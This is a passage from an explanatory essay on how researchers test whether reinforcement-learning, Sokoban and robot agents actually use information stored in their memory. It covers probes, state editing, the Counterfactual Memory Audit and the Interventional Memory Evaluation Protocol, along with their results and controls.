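The memory was just as useful when the probe had to travel from $T$ back to $S$. A person who had memorised only a sequence of moves would find it much less helpful in reverse, although a trained network could perhaps learn to reverse the sequence. Wijmans and colleagues also report that some of the probes' shortcuts went through places the first agent had never visited, which is better evidence of something like a map than the return trips are.

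But forgetting may explain part of the improvement. In a separate test, the researchers trained networks to predict from the agent's memory where it had been up to 256 steps earlier. The networks made larger errors for positions on detours that looped back on themselves. If the first agent's memory had already dropped the detours, the probe could skip them without comparing routes on a map.

### Decodable information and used information

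A probe's success does not show whether the first agent used the information the probe found. The probe is newly trained, and it can learn to extract anything in the memory that helps it. The first agent also never had to act on its final memory state, because Wijmans and colleagues copied that state after the agent's journey had ended.

Two tests separate content from use. A fact $C$, such as the position of a wall, is decodable from a memory if some function $f$ gets it right more often than is possible without the memory:

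$$\Pr\big(f(m_t)=C\big)>\text{best rate without } m_t$$

The agent uses the fact if changing only that fact in its memory changes what it does:

$$\Pr\big(a_t\mid do(m_{t-1}=m_C),\,o_t\big)\neq\Pr\big(a_t\mid do(m_{t-1}=m_{C'}),\,o_t\big)$$

where $m_C$ and $m_{C'}$ are memories that differ only in whether they contain $C$ or an alternative $C'$. If $f$ fails, the fact may still be present in a form that this kind of $f$ can't read.

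The map decoding by Wijmans and colleagues is evidence of the first kind. They trained a network to draw a floor plan of the walkable space from an agent's final memory. The network made predictions only for places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. When an agent had kept close to one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, forming a corridor.

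The agent had never touched that second wall. The network had evidently learned what houses tend to look like and filled in the gap, and Wijmans and colleagues accept that the memory alone would not be enough to draw the plan. The untrained agent's score is an important baseline because it benefits from the same guessing. The 20-point difference is due to what the trained agent had learned to store.

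When Wijmans and colleagues tried the same decoding on sighted agents, which had a depth camera, they found no convincing evidence of a map. They suggest that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. That would fit the results on off-loading, where agents that could rely on a wall often didn't learn to remember. But a different decoder might have found a map in the sighted agents' memory.

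Another result suggests, but does not show, that the agents use information stored in their memory. They had no collision sensor, yet a simple classifier could detect from the memory whether the last action had led to a collision, with 98% accuracy. Ten of the memory's 3,072 values were enough for 96%. An agent that finds its way by bumping into walls could benefit from this signal. One could test whether the agent uses it by setting those ten values to their usual pattern after a collision while the agent crosses open floor, then checking whether it turns as if it had hit something.

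Together, the shortening and transplant experiments make a good case that the agents navigate with something like a map. Shortening shows that the first agent's behaviour depends on observations from hundreds of steps earlier, and the transplant shows that its memory contains information about the layout. But the experiments don't establish that the agent depends on the layout information in particular. Testing that requires changing the memory's content and observing the original agent, rather than a new agent that receives its memory. This can be done by swapping two complete histories at a moment when the agent's observation is identical in both, or by editing the memory in place.

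### Writing a different plan into a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited an agent's recurrent state in place. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent has three recurrent layers and updates them three times before each move. Each layer's state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Bush and colleagues guessed that a square's numbers might represent what the agent was going to do there. They considered the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

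To read these values they used linear probes, which are among the simplest decoders. For each value $k$, a probe learns a list of 32 weights $w_k$ and computes a score from the square's state $g$:

$$l_k=w_k\cdot g$$

The probe outputs the value with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, too few to do much planning itself. Bush and colleagues also trained probes directly on the picture of the board. These did far worse, so most of the computation that predicts the agent's future moves must happen in the agent's network.

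When the experimenters applied the probes to every square at once, the outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes developed over several updates, starting from a box or a target and growing toward the other. The decoded routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving. These results show that the memory contained information about routes, but the routes could still have been a by-product of a decision that the network made elsewhere.

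To test use, Bush and colleagues wrote the probe's weights back into the agent. They replaced the state of a chosen square with

$$g'=g+w_k$$

The edit always raises the score for value $k$, which becomes $w_k\cdot g+\lVert w_k\rVert^2$. The agent may not behave accordingly, because the experimenters derived the weights only from what the state predicts, not from what they wanted the agent to do.

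The researchers designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, and the agent normally took the short one. In one set of puzzles, the agent had to walk to another part of the board. In the other set, it had to push a box to a target. At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" to squares along the short route. They also added a direction to the square where the long route began, until the agent had followed it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

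The control used the same edits with random weights, scaled to a similar size. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over five probes of each kind, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 (0.5) | 33.7 (32.7) | 56.2 (1.4) | 31.5 (13.9) |
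| 2 | 90.1 (1.9) | 29.8 (36.8) | 72.7 (1.1) | 30.9 (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 (0.0) | 27.8 (37.9) | 80.6 (2.4) | 4.1 (5.4) |

This is much stronger evidence that the agent uses its memory than a drop in performance would be. Noise in the robot's memory made it fail, but failure can have many causes. Here the agent still solved a difficult puzzle, using a route that the experimenters had specified in advance and that it would not otherwise have chosen. The probes also showed that the plan itself changed after the edit, so the edit apparently did more than steer the agent away from one square.

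The random edits worked more often than one might expect. A standard deviation larger than the average success rate means that some random weights rerouted the agent quite often and others hardly ever did. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the squares of the short route can sometimes put the agent off it. The cleanest comparison is for boxes in the third layer, where the trained probes succeeded 80.6% of the time and random weights 4.1%. A stricter control would write a valid but different direction into the same squares and check that the agent went that way instead. The 200 puzzles of each type are also rotated and mirrored versions of 25 designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

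Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent after every million moves in the first part of its training. The copies whose plans the probes could read best also benefited most from extra time to think before moving. This supports the view that the agent uses the plans, although two abilities can improve together during training without one depending on the other.

The experiment is of limited use for studying memory because the whole Sokoban board is always visible, so the agent never has to remember a cue that has disappeared. The experimenters changed the agent's plan, which it could work out again from the board at any time. They repeated the main edit at every step, so the results don't show how long a single change would have lasted. Bush and colleagues even found preliminary signs of similar planning in a network without recurrence, which must build its plan afresh for every move.

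The method still applies to the corridor task. An experimenter could train a linear probe to tell from the LSTM agent's state whether the agent had passed grass or sand. After a grass cue, they would subtract the probe's "grass" weights from the state, add its "sand" weights, and see whether the agent turned right. If it did so reliably, and random edits of the same size had no such effect, the stored cue would be guiding the turn. If the agent still turned left, it might not be using the cue, or the network might hold a second copy that the probe had missed.

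## Testing whether remembered facts guide the choice

Bush and colleagues had good evidence that their Sokoban agent used its memory, because it followed the plan they had written into that memory. Many studies show only that the agent's action changed when its memory did, and almost any disturbance to the memory can cause that. Two protocols from 2026 therefore compare the agent's choice with the content of its memory and add controls for the effect of the disturbance.

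### Changes that have nothing to do with the stored fact

A policy that samples its actions at random can act differently even when its memory hasn't changed. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, tested robot policies that receive the previous camera image along with the current one. They replaced the network's internal record of the earlier image with one from another episode and measured how much the action changed. Replacing the record with itself still changed the action by about 0.15 on their scale because of the random sampling. After subtracting this baseline, they found that blacking out the current image raised the earlier image's influence by only 0.043.

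An irrelevant memory can serve as a placebo. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested whether stored memories, such as one about a Democratic identity, change which news outlets language-model agents cite. Across six models, a memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect on any of five measures. One model, Fable, included right-leaning outlets 20 percentage points more often with the houseplant memory (*p* = 0.022), but chance alone would produce one or two such results in thirty comparisons (six models on five measures).

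Memory can also improve performance without supplying relevant information. In *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) replaced video models' memories at the moment of retrieval and left everything else unchanged. When one model predicted what a camera would see on returning to a place, an average of unrelated memories from training helped about as much as the correct memory on two of three datasets. The generic memory seems to have repaired the model's internal representation of the scene. By contrast, the score of SAM 2, which tracks objects through video, fell from 0.926 to 0.182 when the correct memory was replaced with that of another object.

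A test of use should therefore check whether the choice follows the new content. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chameleon*, tested this with a robot that has to add several seasonings and keep track of which it has added. The robot's next choice matched its original memory 93% of the time. When they replaced the relevant part of the memory, the choice matched the replacement 87% of the time. Removing the relevant part lowered the match to 40%, while removing irrelevant parts left it at 90%. This is good evidence that the robot uses its memory on average, but it doesn't show whether the robot can be relied on in any particular situation.

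### Two pasts that lead to the same present

Zhang and colleagues designed their Counterfactual Memory Audit to test individual decisions. They applied it mainly to Mem-0, the robot policy that keeps a long-lasting anchor observation alongside its 30 most recent ones. Mem-0 and its tasks come from *RMBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks that require memory. In the Put Back task, the robot takes a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. By then all the candidate trays are empty, so the current image doesn't show where the block came from.

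The audit has four steps.

1. Create two histories using only movements that belong to the task. In one, the block comes from tray 0, and in the other it comes from tray 1. Let the policy form its memory normally in each.
2. Bring both histories to the same present. Check that the camera images, joint positions, instruction, recent actions, controller state and clocks are identical.
3. Query the policy once with each memory, using the same random seed, and save the two action sequences.
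4. Score both sequences twice, first as if the block had come from tray 0 and then as if it had come from tray 1.

Zhang and colleagues excluded any pair that failed the check in step 2, without looking at the actions or replacing the pair. This prevented them from searching until they found pairs that gave the result they wanted. Sharing the seed removes the kind of random variation that Liao and Cao had to subtract.

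### Scoring the choice

Let $A_0$ be the action sequence that the policy produces with the memory of tray 0, and $A_1$ the one it produces with the memory of tray 1. Sensitivity, $S$, is the average distance between $A_0$ and $A_1$. It ignores the direction of the change, so two different paths to the same tray also count as a change.

The signed choice score $F$ (unrelated to the floor cue in the corridor task) does have a direction. Let $Y_w(A)$ be +1 if sequence $A$ heads for the correct tray when the block came from tray $w$, −1 if it heads for the other tray, and 0 if it clearly favours neither. Then

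$$F=\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\big(Y_0(A_0)+Y_1(A_1)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs and seeds. Three invented pairs, each with one seed, show how it works.

| Pair | Choice with memory of tray 0 | Choice with memory of tray 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tray 0 | Tray 1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| 2 | Tray 0 | Tray 0 | (1 − 1)/2 = 0 |
| 3 | Tray 0 | Neither | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 |

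$F$ is the average of the three scores, which is 0.5 here. It also equals twice the share of correct choices plus the share of unclear ones, minus 1, or 2(4/6) + 1/6 − 1. A policy that always picks the same tray and one that never makes a clear choice both score 0, so Zhang and colleagues also report the separate rates.

Two sequences can head for the same tray and still differ in how much they achieve. If $V_w(A)$ is the progress that $A$ makes toward tray $w$, the matched-world value is

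$$U=\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\big(V_0(A_0)-V_0(A_1)+V_1(A_1)-V_1(A_0)\big)\right]$$

Suppose $A_0$ moves the block 30% of the way to tray 0 and $A_1$ moves it 10%, while for tray 1 $A_0$ moves it 0% and $A_1$ moves it 20%. Then $U$ is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. Because $U$ compares both sequences on the same tray, a tray that is easy to reach gives no advantage.

The strictest measure is reliability. A pair is fully reliable only if both memories lead to the correct tray under every seed. With the three seeds used for Put Back, all six choices must be correct.

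### When every action changes but the choice does not

Zhang and colleagues also audited Swap, a task in which the robot exchanges two identical blocks among three trays and then presses a button. They ran the test after the robot had lifted a block and before it chose an empty tray.

| | Put Back | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 64 | 24 |
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 | 24 |
| Sensitivity $S$ | 0.054 | 0.059 |
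| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| $F$ | 0.529 | 0 |
| $U$ | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 | 0 |

In all 24 Swap pairs, the robot went to the same tray with either memory, so one choice in each pair was right and the other wrong. Memory changed the robot's path but not its decision, so the slightly higher sensitivity in Swap doesn't show that memory mattered more to the choice of tray. The slightly negative $U$ means that the change of path did a little more harm than good.

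In Put Back, memory influenced the choice, but only 20 of the 64 pairs were fully reliable. If each choice had an independent 72.9% chance of being correct, about 10 pairs would have been fully reliable, so the failures were concentrated in some pairs. Most failures occurred when the block belonged at target 3, where the robot chose correctly 11.5% of the time, compared with at least 86.5% for each of the other three targets. If all four targets appeared equally often, half the pairs would include target 3 and have almost no chance of being fully reliable. Zhang and colleagues did not move target 3, so they can't say whether its location caused the failures.

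These results are hard to reconcile with Mem-0's performance in ordinary episodes before the audit, when it succeeded in 20 of 20 Put Back episodes and 19 of 20 Swap episodes. The difference may arise because the audit scores only a short sequence of actions, while in an ordinary episode the robot replans repeatedly and can correct a bad start. Zhang and colleagues also could not recreate the 24 Swap pairs exactly in ordinary episodes, so the score of zero may partly reflect states that the robot rarely encounters.

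The scoring appears sound. A controller that Zhang and colleagues designed to follow the correct branch scored $F=1$ on all 48 pairs they gave it. Using the same action for both memories scored 0, as it must.

### Irrelevant differences between the pasts

Two histories that differ in where the block came from also differ in how the robot moved, and the robot's choice might depend on the movement. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each origin with two detours, which were mirror images with the same number of memory updates. All four histories ended in the same present situation.

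The robot chose correctly 75.3% of the time after one detour and 75.7% after the other. The 90% intervals for the detour's effects on choice and value, and for its interaction with the block's origin, all fell within limits set in advance. The limit for choice was ten percentage points either way. The result covers only these two detours.

### Replacing a whole history

In a second kind of test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the memory during ordinary Put Back episodes and let the robot finish. They tested Mem-0 and another policy, BridgeVLA++. For each policy, they ran 48 continuations with the robot's own history rebuilt and 48 with an inserted history in which the block belonged elsewhere. With the robot's own history, BridgeVLA++ succeeded in all 48 and Mem-0 in 47. With the inserted history, both policies failed every time, and in all 96 continuations the robot committed to the target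 in that history.

Rebuilding the robot's own history used the same kind of replacement but caused almost no harm, so the replacement procedure can't explain the failures. Clearing the memory also reduced success, to 5 or 6 of 24 episodes depending on when it was cleared. But the robot's first sustained movement was toward the inserted target 58 to 67 percentage points more often with the inserted history than with a cleared memory.

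The timing of the measurement partly explains why memory redirected every episode here when only 20 pairs were fully reliable in the audit. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the history at an early point, the next action sequence never showed a clear choice, but all 24 continuations with each history later went to the matching target. When they replaced it at a later point, the next sequence already matched the history in 21 of 24 cases. A test that measures only the next few movements can therefore miss a memory that guides the robot later.

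### Restoring a memory after a fault

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of restoring a lost memory in 36 Swap episodes. They introduced a fault that cleared Mem-0's memory, let the robot run for 30 or 90 more commands, and then compared three continuations.

| Condition | Successes out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No fault | 26 |
| Fault, nothing restored | 6 |
| Fault, anchor restored | 20 |
| Fault, whole memory rebuilt | 20 |

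Restoring the 4,096-byte anchor raised the success rate by 38.9 percentage points (95% interval 27.8 to 50.0) and recovered 14 of the 20 successes lost to the fault. Rebuilding the whole memory did no better because the memory had already refilled with the 30 recent observations by then, so the two restored memories were identical.

*RMBench* had already found that without the anchor, Mem-0's success fell from 67% to 15% on Swap and from 90% to 35% on Put Back. The restoration experiment shows that the original anchor still helps after the robot has spent some time without it. But the anchor summarises a whole observation, so its benefit doesn't show which fact in that observation the robot needed.

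### The audit on a physical robot

Zhang and colleagues retrained parts of Mem-0 for a two-armed robot and repeated the audit with eight pairs of histories per task. In 32 attempts at Put Back, the robot selected the correct target six times and the wrong one six times, made no selection 19 times, and gave a mixed result once. It completed nine manipulations, five of them at the wrong target. On a second task, Repick, it selected correctly eight times and wrongly six times. In both tasks, the robot failed to get all four attempts right for any pair.

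These figures are only weak evidence about memory, because the robot often failed to choose anything. Changing the random seed moved its joints by 0.0674 radians on average, almost nine times as much as swapping its memory did (0.0076). Repeating the same saved history with the same seed didn't reliably reproduce the direction of movement. The robot's operators, who were not blinded to the conditions, also assigned the labels.

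### Changing a fact and preserving it

The second protocol tests whether a particular stored fact affects the outcome. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, call it the Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol. It compares matched runs with and without a change to memory. If $b$ of $n$ pairs go from success to failure after the change and $c$ go from failure to success, then

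$$D=\frac{b-c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{flip rate}=\frac{b+c}{n}$$

When the change blocks access to memory, $D$ is the memory's net benefit. The flip rate also counts flips in opposite directions, which cancel out in $D$ and in McNemar's test.

A high flip rate still doesn't show that the agent uses the stored fact. Luo, Xie and colleagues therefore make two kinds of replacement through the same routine. One inserts a record with a different value for the fact, such as a red target instead of a blue one. The other inserts a record from a different episode with the same value. The second record may differ in the robot's pose or the appearance of the scene, but it preserves the fact. The effect specific to the fact is

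$$\theta=\text{flip rate}_{\text{different fact}}-\text{flip rate}_{\text{same fact}}$$

Two further controls show how easily outcomes flip. The first repeats the episode exactly, with the same memory, to measure the baseline rate of flips. The second makes a change that has no meaning for the task, by moving every stored number to the next value the computer can represent. For a 32-bit number near 1, this is a change of about one part in ten million.

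### The smallest possible change

Luo, Xie and colleagues applied these controls to Remember Color, the cube-matching task from the *μVLA* experiments, with three or five colours. The robot attempted each episode twice and kept its memory from the first attempt. They altered that memory at the start of the second attempt, in 388 matched pairs.

| Change to the stored records | Outcomes that flipped |
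|---|---|
| None (exact repeat) | 0% |
| Smallest numerical change | 11.9% |
| Replacement with the same colour | 13.1% |
| Replacement with a different colour | 14.2% |

The 14.2% is not good evidence that the robot uses the remembered colour, because a meaningless control change flipped almost as many outcomes. Averaged over the two versions of the task, changing the colour flipped 1.03 percentage points more outcomes than preserving it, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to 4.4. That interval lies within the limit of 7.5 points either way that Luo, Xie and colleagues had set for treating the two as equivalent.

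Tiny changes can have large effects because each action influences the next observation. A slightly different grip can make a cube slip, after which the two runs differ widely. The numerical change altered the first actions in every pair but flipped only 46 outcomes. Those 46 episodes were about three times as likely as the average episode to flip when a colour record was replaced, so some episodes seem sensitive to any disturbance.

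The 11.9% can't be attributed to the numerical change alone, because the program also had to install the altered records, a routine that the exact repeat skipped. Installing the robot's own unaltered records would have separated the two effects. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of control, and restoring the original memory reproduced the saved actions exactly.

The robot had little reason to use the stored colour, because the second attempt showed the coloured cube again. It was also barely better than chance, succeeding 34.0% of the time with three colours and 23.5% with five. A robot that can't reliably match a colour it has just seen is unlikely to use one from an earlier episode. In 17% to 30% of the second attempts with replaced records, the robot made at least one decision without using any unmodified replacement record, although records that had merged with new observations kept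 some of the replaced content.

To check whether the test could detect a real effect, Luo, Xie and colleagues added small colour-dependent pushes of varying strength to the robot's actions after the policy had chosen them. The test did not detect the three weakest pushes. The weakest push it detected produced a difference of 7.2 percentage points, so the result for Remember Color doesn't rule out smaller effects.

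### Memory that helps a little, or does harm

In the Shell Game, the robot sees which of three cups hides an object and must touch that cup. When the cameras were blacked out after the cups closed, access to memory raised the success rate from 69.5% to 73.5%. The gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) but smaller than the ten percentage points Luo, Xie and colleagues set as their criterion.

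Success in this task isn't a good measure of memory, because any touch of the correct cup counts, even after the robot has tried another. With the cameras on, the first cup the robot visited was correct in 88 of 177 successful episodes with memory and in 88 of 178 without it. The robot may have tried one cup after another.

Luo, Xie and colleagues also trained the memory components of the same policy on demonstrations. On recorded data, the trained network predicted actions better with the correct memory than with a mismatched or empty one, so the memory's content affected its predictions. But when the network controlled the robot, keeping the memory reduced the success rate from 18.4% to 10.2%. The demonstrations lasted about 12 to 20 frames and the robot's own episodes 60 to 90, so the memory may have contained situations unlike those in training. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

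### ChainBench: a task that requires the past

Luo, Xie and colleagues built ChainBench so that success requires information from an earlier episode. In one episode, the robot finds out which drawer contains an object. Other episodes in the same scene then add distracting records, and in some chains a later episode changes the object's location. Finally, the robot faces closed drawers that look the same wherever the object is, and it can choose only one.

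In the main study of 202 chains, each with two possible answers, they scored the decision separately from the movement.

| Condition | Correct decisions | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| Shuffled records | 51.5% | 38.6% |
| Original fact, ignoring updates | 52.0% | 39.1% |
| Full memory | 100% | 74.3% |
| Correct decision supplied | 100% | 74.3% |

Full memory raised success by 35.2 percentage points and never turned a success into a failure. The remaining failures came from the robot's movements. Even when given the correct decision, the robot opened the drawer only 74.3% of the time. Without memory, 53.0% of decisions were correct, and multiplying that by 74.3% gives 39.4%, close to the observed success rate. The two bottom rows match exactly because the researchers recorded one execution for each drawer and reused it in every condition where that drawer was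 chosen.

The memory in this study was easy to use because the researchers kept the latest correct record themselves, and a fixed program retrieved it and read out the answer. No language model took part in the decision. The result therefore shows that correct records can help a robot, but not that an agent can decide for itself what to store or discard. On the 97 chains in which the fact had changed, a system with only the outdated record was wrong every time.

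A separate test on 401 chains applied the replacement controls to the program that reads the records. The smallest numerical change and replacement records with the same fact changed no decisions, while replacement records with a different fact changed all 401. A working lookup program should behave this way, so the test mainly checks that the protocol can detect when a fact is used. Luo, Xie and colleagues did not run the full set of replacements on the robot's movements, because merely repeating the same instruction changed about 27% of outcomes.

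They also disclose that they developed the four-part framework and its criteria for interpretation after the experiments had ended, although many of the individual experiments had limits set in advance. Their check on whether the replaced records were still in use at each decision also came later, and it led them to withdraw one set of Shell Game results as evidence about facts. Applying the protocol to new experiments with the criteria fixed beforehand would test it more fairly.

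### What each protocol can establish

The Counterfactual Memory Audit gives more direct evidence about a single decision. Only the memory differs, so it must explain any change in the choice, and the direction of the change shows whether the memory helped. But because the experimenter replaces the whole history, finding which part mattered requires added controls such as the detours. The audit also doesn't measure how often a robot meets such ambiguous situations in normal use. In two comparisons on held-out data, its scores predicted no better than strong simple baselines.

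The Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol can isolate a fact more precisely, and it covers whole episodes without requiring two histories that lead to the same present situation. But it needs replacement records that differ from the originals mainly in that fact, a way to confirm that the replacements reach the policy, and a task that can't be solved without the records. None of the experiments on learned robot memories met all three conditions. Their results therefore show that outcomes are sensitive to disturbing the memory, but not whether the policies use the stored facts.

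The same distinction applies to written notes. When Luo, Mao and colleagues emptied or exchanged their coding agents' notes, they kept the rest of the procedure the same, including a step that forced the agent to re-read the notes file but withheld the result. That experiment tested the notes as a whole. To test a single fact, an experimenter could change only the colour of the phone case in the shopping notes and see whether the agent buys the other curtain. As a control, the experimenter could reword the notes without changing the colour.

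### Both protocols in the corridor

In the corridor task of Déletang and colleagues, the audit would begin with one run past grass and another past sand. Left alone, the agent would end up beside a different wall in each run, so the experimenter would have to use forced steps to bring both runs to the same tile at the junction, after the same number of steps and with the same last action. The LSTM agent's memory would then be the only difference between the runs.

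At the junction, the next move is the choice. If it is always left or right, and the two cues are equally common, $F$ simplifies to

$$F=\Pr(\text{left}\mid\text{grass memory})-\Pr(\text{left}\mid\text{sand memory})$$

$F$ is the same quantity as $\Delta$, the effect of the cue with position held fixed, except that $F$ holds everything about the present fixed, not only position. For the LSTM agent, $\Delta$ was about 0.99 in the displacement results, so its $F$ should be similar. The agent without memory would receive the same observation and random numbers in both runs, so it would make the same move, giving $S=0$ and $F=0$.

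In the second protocol, the experimenter would write different memories into the LSTM after a grass cue. The flip rates below are invented to show how an agent that uses the cue would differ from one that ignores it but is easily disturbed.

| Memory written in after grass | Agent uses the cue | Agent ignores the cue but is easily disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Its own, with the smallest numerical change | 0% | 10% |
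| From another grass episode | 1% | 15% |
| From a sand episode | 99% | 15% |

All four memories, including the unchanged one, should go through the same writing routine, so that the routine itself can't explain the differences. The donor memories should come from the same tile and time step. Otherwise the replacement could change the agent's step count as well as the remembered cue, and the agent might turn too early or too late.
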